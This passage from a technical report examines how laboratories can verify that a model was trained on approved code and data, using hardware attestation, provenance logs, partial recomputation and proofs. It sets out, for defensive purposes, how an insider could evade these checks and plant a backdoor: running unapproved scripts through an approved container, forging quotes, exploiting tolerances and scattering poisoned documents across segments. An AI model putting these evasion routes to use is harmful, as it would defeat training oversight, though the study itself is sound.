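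Mistakes in the rules can be as harmful as deliberate changes. NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired to assess Confidential Space, warned that rules omitting the `STABLE` condition could give a container on a debug version of the system image access to protected resources on Amazon's cloud. Debug images let the operator log in with full administrator rights, and the container's digest would still be correct. Before relying on its rules, a laboratory should test them with jobs that ought to fail, including one on a debug image and one with an altered flag.

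A data owner also has to trust the verifier. Google's attestation service was the only verifier available for Confidential Space until May 2026, when Google added support for Intel's. Using Intel's verifier makes the attestation result less dependent on Google, but Intel gets the expected values for the system images from Google, so the data owner still has to trust Google about which images are safe. Intel also doesn't show users the policy that applies those values.

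Google's overview of Confidential Space describes measurements in a virtual security chip, which is software that Google provides along with the hypervisor. This may be acceptable for a Google customer who worries about another company's staff. It's less reassuring for a laboratory that copies the design on its own cluster, because the laboratory's administrators would control the equivalent software and might be able to forge its measurements. The laboratory should therefore use quotes signed by the processor, as Parma does. Google's documentation also lists Intel's hardware as the root of trust for Confidential Space machines that use Intel's TEE.

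### Updates and rollbacks

Google released a new system image every month from December 2025 to June 2026. Approvers can require one exact version, but they have to sign again whenever it needs a security fix. If they accept any image with the `STABLE` attribute, as Google Cloud recommends, Google can change the system that an approved job runs on without asking them.

A third attribute, `LATEST`, is a poor fit for long runs. An image loses it after about a month, when a newer image appears, and the launcher requests a new token every hour. The example job could therefore fail attestation partway through its three weeks even if nothing on its machines had changed. An image keeps `STABLE` for about six months. From 1 April 2027, Google will remove the attribute after that period, and may remove it earlier if there is a critical vulnerability. A three-week job that starts on an image five and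 a half months old could then lose access in its last week.

With Parma, any change to a container image requires a new execution policy and an update to every release policy that contains the old policy's digest. Johnson and colleagues list this as a limitation but say it's desirable in many cases. This requirement suits an approved training run, where a changed image should go back to the approvers.

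When the approvers sign a new image digest, they also need to withdraw the old one from the key service. Suppose they replace an image because its data loader lets some files through unchecked. If the key service still accepts the old policy, a researcher can start the flawed version and receive the key with a valid quote.

The processor's firmware, its built-in software, needs updates too. On Intel machines, the token includes a firmware status, but Google Cloud explains that this status reflects what was current when Google began its rollout. A job's firmware can therefore be listed as up to date even if it has a flaw that Intel has since fixed.

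Someone who controls the disk can also roll back individual blocks. The encryption in both designs detects an altered block but not an older version of the same block, which was once valid. Google uses a new key at each start, so an attacker can only restore blocks written since the latest start, and it considers the attack highly complex. A Merkle tree over the writable disk would detect the rollback, but Johnson and colleagues expect a huge slowdown because each write would change every digest from that block up to the root. If a training program keeps its list of completed data files on that disk, an attacker might restore an old list to make it train on some files twice. Keeping the list in protected memory avoids this.

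### An approved container that runs any script

Suppose the approved command is `bash /shared/run.sh`. If the chip is genuine, the system image is current, and the image digest, arguments and environment variables all match, the key service releases the dataset key. The container then runs the script's current contents, even if they have changed since approval. An image whose start-up program downloads the branch `main` has the same flaw.

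Attestation can't prevent this, because the container behaves exactly as approved. Google Cloud excludes attacks through a workload's third-party dependencies from its threat model and assumes that someone has audited the image before the owners share data with it. In an earlier review of Confidential Space, NCC Group also excluded attacks in which the workload's author collaborates. Google treats the author and the operator as separate parties who distrust each other, but in a laboratory, one researcher may both write the training program and launch it. In that case, approvers most need to consider the attacks that NCC Group excluded.

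Reviewers therefore have to look for every way an input can become code, including through pickle checkpoints and settings files that name a Python function for the program to call. Removing the shell and package installer from the image blocks the easiest ways. The Python interpreter has to stay, so the program also needs to refuse code from outside the image.

If a job needs to load code later, a small approved loader could add each file's digest to the machine's register before running it. But if the program already has the key to the whole dataset, a later quote that reveals a bad script comes too late to protect the data. The key service could therefore divide the dataset into 21 parts with separate keys and release one key a day, asking for a new quote and log each time. If someone introduced an unapproved script on day nine, it could read at most that day's data and anything the job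 had kept from earlier days. The script might take over the loader and stop it from recording more files, but it couldn't remove its own digest from the register, so the key service would refuse to release the key for day ten.

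## Atlas, confidential GPUs and attested training

Confidential Space protects one container on one machine. A laboratory usually makes a model in several jobs, and the main one may need thousands of GPUs. Atlas, a prototype from Intel Labs, links attested records across these jobs. Its tests did not include attested GPUs or training on several machines, so a large run also depends on the attestation that GPU makers provide and on a way to tie many machines to one approval.

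### One fine-tuning job in Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) considers a company that trains models on rented machines and downloads data from public hubs. The paper assumes that the provider or the hub may alter files, and that the company may leave things out of its records. It also assumes that the people who verify the records and the service that stores them can be trusted.

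The prototype works with Kubeflow, an open-source system that runs machine-learning work as pipelines, or sequences of steps. The Atlas client runs in its own container beside the pipeline, so engineers need to change little of their training code. The client writes its records in the format of C2PA, a standard that photographers and news organizations use to document a picture's origin and edits. In C2PA, such a record is also called a manifest, but it describes the history of one file.

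Suppose a team fine-tunes BERT, a small language model, to sort bug reports. (Spoczynski and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, but the bug reports and digests here are invented.) An earlier job cleaned the reports and produced a dataset with the digest `4c9a…d2e0`. The client signed a record of that job and sent it to the log. The record's own digest is `a815…6f3c`.

The training job runs in a virtual machine protected by TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. The client gets a quote from the hardware and checks the environment before the pipeline starts. When the pipeline takes in the dataset and the BERT weights, the client computes their digests and queries a verification service. The service checks the signatures, compares the digests with the expected values in the log, checks the hardware evidence from the cleaning job, and traces the dataset's history as far back as its rules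 require. Atlas can therefore detect a swapped dataset before training, whereas AIBoMGen computes its digests after training.

During training, Kubeflow reports events such as new checkpoints and changed parameters, and the client links each checkpoint to the dataset and settings. When training ends, the client computes the trained model's digest, `e7d5…380b`, and signs a record with a key that the TEE generated. This record lists the input and output digests and includes `a815…6f3c`, which links it to the record of the cleaning job. Anyone who has the model can follow these links back to the original bug reports.

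The log is a modified version of Rekor, an open-source log for software signatures. It checks each record's signature and measurements before adding the record to an append-only Merkle tree, so anyone with a copy of an earlier root could detect an edited entry.

Approvers could use Atlas to enforce a manifest by supplying the expected values themselves, which for the example job would include the digests of the image, the data list and the starting checkpoint. Two parts of the design would need care if researchers can write to shared storage. Atlas saves time by remembering which files it has already verified, but a remembered result for `/shared/models/base/latest` is no longer valid if someone has since replaced the file. The client also runs separately from the training program, so if each reads the file for itself, someone may be able to change it between the two reads.

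### Results from two small models

Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8 percent to training time in all their tests, mainly from writing the C2PA records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and give no times for individual runs, so it is hard to predict how much time Atlas would add to a longer job.

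The Atlas paper describes fine-tuning BERT and a reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The reranker was based on models with about 2 billion weights, and the example job's model is 35 times larger. The paper leaves distributed training for later because TEEs on different machines would need a way to check one another. The prototype protects data moving between the processor and the GPU but doesn't attest the GPU itself. The paper also warns that job schedulers on older computing clusters often lack the detailed monitoring that Atlas needs.

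Atlas suggests that research environments could reduce the overhead by doing most of their verification when a model is published or deployed. That would be too late for a dangerous model, and AIBoMGen's records have the same problem.

### AICert and Laminator

AICert is a prototype by the company Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. It takes its measurements with a virtual trusted platform module (TPM), as Millet explains in *AICert v1.0*. Confidential Space uses the same kind of virtual security chip.

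According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the virtual machine fills registers 0 to 13 with measurements of its software as it boots. AICert then adds the digests of the training inputs to register 14, builds a container with those inputs, and runs the fine-tuning program. Afterwards it adds the digest of the output weights to register 8 and requests a signed quote of all the registers. This single quote ties the boot software, configuration and data to the resulting weights. Another page of Mithril Security's documentation puts the inputs and weights in the last two registers, so a verifier would have to find out which layout a certificate uses.

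AICert measures the inputs before training, so a key service could in principle withhold the data if any input was wrong. The prototype has no such step, and the user instead gets a certificate at the end and compares the digests by hand. A TPM also doesn't hide the program's memory from the host, so an administrator might alter the training program after AICert has measured it.

AICert doesn't examine the code or data for backdoors, as Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* acknowledges. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) therefore goes too far in saying that a verifier can use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors.

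The prototype covers only fine-tuning, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with data publicly available online. Aguirre and Millet say they designed it to work with GPUs, but the documentation lists GPU support as "coming soon". The documentation also warns against using AICert in production, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeated that warning as of August 2025.

*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) deals more carefully with the gap between checking a file and using it. It runs PyTorch in an Intel SGX enclave, a TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Its modified version of Python's file-opening function copies each input file into the enclave's memory, computing the file's digest as it copies. PyTorch then uses that copy, which the host can't replace. After training, the enclave signs a statement with the digests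 of the model, its architecture, the dataset and the training configuration.

Laminator reports results for six small models trained on ordinary processors, the largest with 14.7 million weights. Measuring and signing added 0.32 percent to the running time of the shortest job, which took 11 seconds, and 0.01 percent or less to jobs that took between five hours and two and a half days. The baseline was the same training in an enclave without the measurements, so these figures leave out the time added by the enclave itself, which may be much larger.

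A 60-terabyte dataset won't fit in an enclave's memory. *PAL*M* (2026), a newer design for Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 GPU, measures datasets held in outside storage, from which the training program reads at random. It uses an incremental multiset hash, a digest of a collection that a program can update as it reads each item and that is the same whatever order the items come in. The manifest would still have to fix the order separately. The hash is complete only when the program has read everything, so the example job should also keep checking each piece against the signed list.

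### How a GPU joins the protected machine

Protecting the processor's memory isn't enough for most AI training, because GPUs have their own memory and firmware and exchange data over links that someone might intercept. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to GPUs. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor. On a machine with several GPUs, it also encrypts traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them. The GPU produces its own signed report and releases the keys for these encrypted sessions only after attestation succeeds.

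A verifier needs the processor's quote, the GPU's report, and evidence that both come from the same machine. Otherwise, an administrator could combine the quote of an approved virtual machine with the report of a genuine GPU in another machine, and train on a GPU whose protections are off. The approved software in the virtual machine can prevent this by requesting a fresh report from each GPU over the encrypted link, checking it, and putting its digest in the part of the processor's quote that software can fill in.

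The GPU's report identifies the device and its state, but not the training program. That program runs on the CPU and sends the GPU small programs called kernels, which do the arithmetic. Linking the GPU's work to the approved image therefore depends on the virtual machine's measurements.

### Tying 256 machines to one manifest

With one processor quote and eight GPU reports per machine, the example job has 256 quotes and 2,048 reports. Even if they are all genuine, they don't prove that the machines are working on the same job. Someone could start the approved image on another machine, as part of a run with different data, and connect that machine to the example job. In data-parallel training, each group of GPUs computes proposed changes to the weights, called gradients, from its own share of the data, and the job averages them. One false participant that sent exaggerated gradients could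 noticeably change the shared model.

A developer could prevent this with a coordinator, a program that runs in a TEE. It would check each machine's quote and GPU reports, then issue the machine a certificate with the manifest's digest, the run number, the launch number and the machine's number, from 1 to 256. The machines would accept connections only from holders of matching certificates and would encrypt the data they exchange. The coordinator would also put a signed list of all the quotes in the log, so that an auditor could see which machines took part.

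| Item | First start | Each restart | Replacement of a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | 256 fresh quotes with the approved system measurement and policy digest `d30f…77be` | The same, with new random numbers | A fresh quote from the new machine |
| GPUs | 2,048 reports with protections on and accepted firmware | The same | Eight reports from the new machine |
| Membership | Certificates for launch 1 | Certificates for the next launch; the old ones stop working | Old machine's certificate withdrawn, its number given to the new one |
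| Weights | Starting checkpoint `b52a…0e3d` | Latest checkpoint in the signed log | The same weights as the other machines |
| Settings and data | `e03b…5f12` and `19d8…c6b7` | The same, from the recorded position in the data | The same settings and position |
| Compute | Count starts at zero | Count continues from the last launch | Count continues |

The coordinator must repeat the hardware checks at every restart because a machine may have rebooted with different software or a GPU may have left its confidential mode. The launch number keeps out a machine still running the previous launch with older weights.

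In many training systems, one failed machine stops the whole job, so replacing it means restarting the job. If the team lets a spare machine join while the others keep running, the spare needs its certificate before it receives any weights or data keys. Its firmware may also be newer than the other machines', so the manifest should list several acceptable firmware versions. Otherwise, the job may have to wait for new signatures.

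The processor-side checks would probably be quick. In Laminator's training tests, Duddu and colleagues got each signed quote in 15 to 31 milliseconds, and 256 machines can request theirs in parallel. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long GPU attestation takes or how much longer a confidential virtual machine takes to start. If these two delays together added five minutes to each of the example job's 24 starts, the accelerators would be idle for two hours in total, at a cost of about $8,000.

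### Training costs on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured training and inference (the use of a finished model) on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each task with and without the protections, using the same disks and GPUs each time. Some of their models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token.

| Task | GPUs | Cost of the protections |
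|---|---|---|
| Training, 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time |
| Training, 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training, mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 8 | 11% more time |
| Inference, mixture of experts, 229 billion weights | 8 | about 3% lower output |
| Inference, the same model | 4 | about 1.5% lower output |
| Inference, 8 billion weights, standard software | 1 | 34–39% lower output |
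| Inference, 72 billion weights, adapted software | 1 | typically about 1% lower output or less |

The protections barely slow arithmetic on the GPU, but they add about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sends to it. These delays add up during inference because the standard software sends many short commands for every token. In a synthetic test, the protections made each step of text generation 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them together, the step took only 4 percent longer.

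Encryption between GPUs is the main thing that slows confidential training, and it reduced the bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent. Using 8-bit numbers is supposed to shorten the computation, but the GPUs still exchange as much data, so encryption takes up a larger share of the time. Asad and Grunseid recommend 16-bit numbers for confidential training, which in their tests were slightly faster than 8-bit numbers even without the protections.

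Their summary gives a training overhead of 10 to 13 percent, which excludes the 8-bit result. They also report only one figure for each training setup, with no measure of variation, although they repeated their main inference test several times.

If the example job took 13 percent longer, it would run for almost 24 days instead of 21. It would need about 134,000 more accelerator-hours, costing $268,000 at $2 each. The approvers would have to raise the compute cap, or the team would have to train on less data.

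The overhead could be higher for training across several machines, which Asad and Grunseid didn't test. GPUs normally send data straight to the network card, but the confidential mode blocks this. The data has to go through the CPUs at both ends, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU in their tests.

For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose each machine in the example job holds a full copy of the model, divided among its eight GPUs. At two bytes per weight, each GPU has 17.5 gigabytes of gradients, and a common method of averaging them sends about twice that amount. This would take 3.5 seconds per batch at 10 gigabytes per second, compared with 0.7 seconds at 50. If a batch normally took 20 seconds, the extra 2.8 seconds would add 14 percent, though a program can hide some of the delay by sending some gradients while computing others. A new standard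 called TDISP should eventually let a protected virtual machine use GPUs and network cards directly, but the tested system didn't support it yet.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), an earlier University of Southern California study on older hardware, reported far larger slowdowns. Training with four GPU TEEs took eight times as long on average as it did without them, and almost 42 times as long for the worst-affected model, because the GPUs had to encrypt every exchange of gradients and check it on arrival. The Blackwell tests used different models and split each one across the GPUs, so the improvement can't be credited to the new hardware alone. A laboratory should test its own program on several machines before promising approvers that attested training will add 13 percent overhead.

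The protections also turn off the usual tools for measuring what happens inside the GPU, because these tools could leak protected data. Researchers would want these tools when a run is slow or unstable. They could debug with the protections off in a separate experiment, but some faults appear only in the full run.

### Following a program after it starts

A quote covers only what a machine loaded, so an attacker may be able to take over a flawed program later without changing any measurement. Control-flow attestation tries to detect this by recording the path a program takes through its code and comparing it with the paths the code allows.

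*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together. It records the path each kernel takes on the GPU, the line of the main program that started the kernel, and the settings used. The line and settings matter because an attacker could substitute one genuine kernel for another, and both would have valid digests and follow valid paths.

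The WarpGuard paper tested its system by reproducing a known attack in which oversized input makes a GPU kernel jump to the wrong function. WarpGuard detected the jump because no valid path led from the first function to the second. The paper argues that WarpGuard would also detect substituted kernels and changed launch settings, but the prototype only lists these launches for a person to inspect. The prototype also collects the processor's path but doesn't check it.

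WarpGuard is far too slow for a large training run. On a small NVIDIA board for robots, it slowed eight inference programs by a factor of 1.9 to about 7 when it recorded only function calls, and by a factor of 15.5 to 120 when it recorded more detail. Lindenmeier and colleagues didn't test training, but even a slowdown by a factor of 1.9 would lengthen the example job from three weeks to almost six and add about $1.9 million to its cost. They expect GPUs with built-in support for recording to reduce the overhead.

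Even a fast version would miss some changes. WarpGuard doesn't cover GPU code that PyTorch compiles during the run, and it trusts the operating system and the GPU's drivers. It also checks the path through the code rather than the numbers the code processes, and a program takes much the same path whether it trains on a poisoned document or a harmless one. Python scripts are similarly hard to check because the Python interpreter reads them as data. If someone edited PyTorch's optimizer, as former colleagues allege in the ByteDance case, the interpreter could still follow valid paths through its own machine code. Control-flow attestation would therefore have to supplement the digest checks on code and data.

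### Staff with physical access

People with physical access to the machines have defeated some current TEEs. Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from Atlas's threat model. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of NVIDIA's protections but did not test whether they hold. Duddu and colleagues point out that anyone who obtained the keys used to sign attestations could undermine the attestations' guarantees, and they rely on the manufacturers to prevent this.

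Data centre workers are best placed to try to obtain a signing key. Some of the example job's interruptions would come from broken hardware, so technicians would have ordinary reasons to open machines and take parts away. If one of them obtained a key, they could produce a valid quote for software that never ran. The coordinator would then admit their machine to the job, the key service would give it the data, and the log would look normal.

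A laboratory can make this harder by accepting quotes only from chips in its own inventory, so that a key from a machine bought elsewhere is useless. When a machine leaves the room, the laboratory should remove its chips from the list until someone has inspected them. It can also require two people for every repair, record who opens which machine, and deny cluster accounts to the people who handle the hardware. These measures protect approvers against a single dishonest technician. They offer much less to an outside regulator checking the laboratory, because the laboratory owns the machines, keeps the inventory and employs the technicians.

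## Recomputing parts of a finished run

Provenance records and hardware quotes are only as reliable as the keys that sign them. A checker who distrusts those keys can rerun part of the training instead. If the run saved checkpoints and recorded the data it used between them, the checker can load one checkpoint, train on the recorded data with the approved code, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

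Suppose someone doubts record 3 in the example job's chain of signed checkpoint records. The checker loads the second checkpoint, `91be…4407`, into the approved image and trains it on batches 10,001 to 15,000 in the approved order. The result should be very close to the third checkpoint, `d8c2…6ea5`. If an insider trained the third checkpoint on other data and forged the record, the result will differ from it by much more.

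Recomputation can also reveal an edited library. If someone changed PyTorch's optimizer inside the running container, as former colleagues allege in the ByteDance case, rerunning the job from a clean copy of the image would produce different weights. The checker needs separate machines and a fresh download of the image, because software copied from the cluster might contain the same edit and reproduce the same wrong result.

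### Why honest results differ

The checker can't just compare digests, because two honest runs rarely produce identical weights. Computers store the values used in training with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time, and another type of GPU may split them differently. These rounding differences carry over into the next batch and grow.

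In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how fast a repeated training run diverges from the original. They trained two image classifiers for 200 passes through 50,000 small images, then repeated the training. They expressed the difference in weights as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. For the smaller classifier, the difference was about 0.1 percent after one repeated batch and about 95 percent after a complete repeat with the same starting weights and data order. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced the 95 percent figure to 57 percent, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It didn't help with the larger classifier.

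The checker therefore has to repeat short segments and allow a tolerance, δ. A segment passes if

distance(recomputed checkpoint, recorded checkpoint) < δ

The tolerance must be larger than the rounding differences from an honest rerun and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. For these classifiers, Jia and colleagues found that saving a checkpoint after each pass through the training data, or every 390 batches, was frequent enough to make such a tolerance possible.

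A tolerance also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom. Any change that moves the weights by less than δ will pass, and many small changes in the same direction can add up.

In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a method for controlling rounding differences between types of GPU. If different GPUs gave identical results, the checker could compare digests without a tolerance. One general way to reduce the differences is to calculate with extra digits and then round the results. For example, 0.12341 and 0.12342 both round to 0.123. But 0.12349 rounds to 0.123 and 0.12351 rounds to 0.124, so numbers near a boundary need special treatment. The extra digits also take more computing time.

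### False training histories

Jia and colleagues designed their method to settle disputes over who owns a model. They considered an adversary who has stolen a finished model and wants to invent a training history for it with less computation than honest training takes. They argued that inventing the history would take at least as much computation as training the model.

*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia et al., 2022) showed that an adversary could produce false histories that passed the check, using a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It traces part of the problem to the tolerance, which nobody can set optimally without a precise model of how rounding noise affects training. Another part comes from a shortcut in the original method, which repeats only the segments where the weights changed most. An adversary can predict those segments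 and prepare them accordingly, so a checker should choose segments at random.

Unlike a model thief, a laboratory insider can afford to train the model and wants to hide what went into it. The insider could choose convenient starting weights after the fact, in the extreme case claiming that training began with the finished model. They could also invent or reorder data until it seems to lead to the right result.

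The signed manifest blocks both, because before the run it fixes the starting checkpoint, the data files and their order. The insider can still exploit the tolerance and the segments that nobody repeats, even with the protected log of checkpoint records.

### Signs that a model trained on the stated data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and this advantage then fades. One of their tests measures the advantage by subtracting the model's prediction error on the text from its average error on texts kept out of training. If the recorded data is genuine, the advantage should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text. They found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models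 with 70 million and 1 billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger Pythia model.

The checker can also use the size of these jumps to set an upper limit on how much data the trainer left out. The checker measures the jumps for texts kept out of training and finds the value below which the lowest 10 percent fall. Far fewer of the texts the model trained on should fall below that value. If 4 percent of a segment's stated texts do, the trainer may have skipped up to 40 percent of them (4 divided by 10). Choi and colleagues report that their methods can use as little as 1.3 percent of the original run's computation.

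This test is better at detecting missing data than added data. If an insider trained on every approved document and 250 poisoned ones, the approved documents would probably still show the expected jump. Choi and colleagues accept that any check that uses much less compute than the run will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and Souly and colleagues needed only such a small change to create their backdoors.

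The checker also needs access to the training data and the weights. Approvers inside a laboratory can get that access easily, but the laboratory may refuse it to an outside regulator.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose the example job consists of 10,000 segments, each about three minutes long, and an insider altered 50 of them. If the checker repeats 200 segments chosen at random, it has a 98 percent chance of missing any given altered segment. The chance that it misses all 50 is about 0.98^50, or 36 percent, so it has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one.

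| Altered segments | Chance of repeating at least one, 200 repeats (2% of compute) | Same, 600 repeats (6% of compute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 27% |
| 50 | 64% | just over 95% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At $2 per accelerator-hour, repeating 200 segments costs about $41,000 and repeating 600 costs about $124,000, compared with about $2 million for the run. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered segment, the checker would have to repeat 9,500 segments, nearly the whole run.

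Storing enough checkpoints is harder. Saving 10,000 checkpoints of 980 gigabytes each would take 9.8 petabytes. The example job saves a checkpoint only every 5,000 batches. If a batch takes 20 seconds, that gives about 18 segments, each more than a day long. Repeating one segment would take over 5 percent of the run's computation, and rounding differences could grow over its 5,000 batches.

The developer could instead log a digest of the weights and optimizer state every three minutes but keep only a few full copies. After each digest is logged, the checker decides at random whether to keep the copies from the start and end of that segment, so the insider can't know beforehand which segments to run honestly. Keeping two copies for each of 200 segments takes 392 terabytes. If all the machines share the work, each digest takes about four seconds, which adds around 2 percent to the run's length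 if training has to wait.

A checker with 64 accelerators could repeat 200 segments in about 13 days. If the checker worked during the three-week run, it might discover a diversion in time for the approvers to stop it. But dividing a batch among 64 accelerators instead of 2,048 changes the order of the additions, so the checker would first have to measure how much results differ between the two arrangements when nobody has cheated.

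The percentages in the table also assume that repeating an altered segment always reveals the change. Suppose each segment contains 36,000 documents and an insider wants to add 250 poisoned ones. If the insider puts one in each of 250 segments, a checker who repeats 200 segments has a 99 percent chance of including at least one altered segment, but a single document may move the weights by less than the tolerance. Putting all 250 in one segment would have a larger effect, but the checker has a 98 percent chance of not repeating that segment.

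Recomputation is a good defence against someone who diverts a substantial part of a run, but stopping a small amount of poisoned data still depends on the digest checks during data loading.

### Checking an untrusted GPU from a TEE

Many GPUs have no TEE support, but the CPUs that control them often do. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a TEE on the CPU to check an untrusted GPU. The paper studies differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person's record. The program computes a gradient for each record, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length C, and adds random noise to the average. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly leave it out.

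In their design, the TEE keeps the official copy of the weights and generates the noise. The GPU does the expensive part, computing and averaging the gradients, and sends the average to the TEE. Only then does the TEE decide at random whether to repeat the calculation. It can do this in the background while training continues, but it issues no certificate until every check has succeeded. If it checks each batch with probability p, it catches at least one of M clearly false averages with probability

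1 − (1 − p)^M

At p = 10 percent, that is 99.5 percent for 50 false averages but only 10 percent for one.

The design also limits how far small deviations can add up. When a check finds a small difference between the two results, the TEE adds it to a running total and stops the training if the total gets too high. A larger difference triggers a second calculation at higher precision. If the GPU's result is plausible given that calculation, the TEE accepts it but counts the event, and stops the run after too many such events. If the result isn't plausible, the TEE stops the run immediately.

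With the settings for GPT-2, deviations totalling more than 9.5 times C have at most a 5 percent chance of passing. In the team's tests, a deviation of length C moved the model about as far as one completely forged batch, so an attacker might be able to steer the model by roughly ten batches' worth without being caught. The team also has to set the tolerances separately for each combination of GPU and TEE.

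Ge and colleagues tested the design on one GPU by fine-tuning language models with up to about 350 million weights. With checks on 10 percent of batches, training took 4.4 to 14.9 percent longer. Training entirely inside the TEE would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long.

The example job has 200 times as many weights as the model in the tests and runs on 2,048 accelerators. In the tests, a TEE with 64 CPUs took eight or nine times as long as the GPU to process each batch, so checking one batch in ten kept it busy most of the time. At the same ratio of CPUs to accelerators, each of the example job's machines would need about 512 CPUs for the checks, more than such machines usually have. Checking 2 percent of batches would need about 100 CPUs per machine, but would have only a 64 percent chance of catching at least one of 50 forged batches. The job's 980-gigabyte checkpoint also wouldn't fit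 in the test system's 512 gigabytes of memory.

The design may work better against a dishonest company than against a saboteur. Ge and colleagues treat fewer than 50 forged batches as tolerable because, in their experiments, a company trying to make its model more accurate gained little from so few. They don't claim this holds for every attack. They calculate that an attacker who concentrated on one person's record could, in the worst case, multiply the privacy loss by hundreds. Someone planting a backdoor also has a narrow aim and might need fewer than 50 batches.

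### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could cover every step without the checker having to repeat any of them. The trainer expresses the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. Anyone can verify the proof quickly without seeing the training data, so a regulator could check a run even if the laboratory doesn't want to show its data.

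*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that produces a proof for each training step. Each proof links the digest of the weights before the step to the digest afterwards, and covers the choice of data, the gradients and the optimizer. The system then combines the step proofs into one proof for the whole run.

The proof still has a tolerance. The equations work with whole numbers, so the system converts fractions to whole numbers and approximates some of the model's functions. It accepts any updated weight that falls within a small interval around the expected value.

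To reduce the computation required, the design leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only small added matrices, a common method called LoRA. A square matrix with 8,192 rows contains 67 million numbers, while the smaller of the paper's two main LoRA settings would add only about 131,000 numbers to train. The example job, however, trains all its weights, and according to the paper, proving such training still requires a lot of computation.

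The paper reports that each proof took 16.8 seconds per step with the smaller setting and 31.2 seconds with one twice as large, on a server with up to four GPUs. Verifying the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds. These claims are hard to assess because the paper doesn't name the model, its size or the proof software. Its figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, allowing a rougher approximation of one function reduced the proving time by 10.8 percent, but the times in the table imply a reduction of about 20 percent.

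Ge and colleagues are much less optimistic. They write that zero-knowledge proofs can make differentially private training more than 1,000 times as expensive, even for models with only 10 million weights, and that the cost grows with model size. Even at 1,000 times the cost of training, a proof for the example job would cost about $2 billion.
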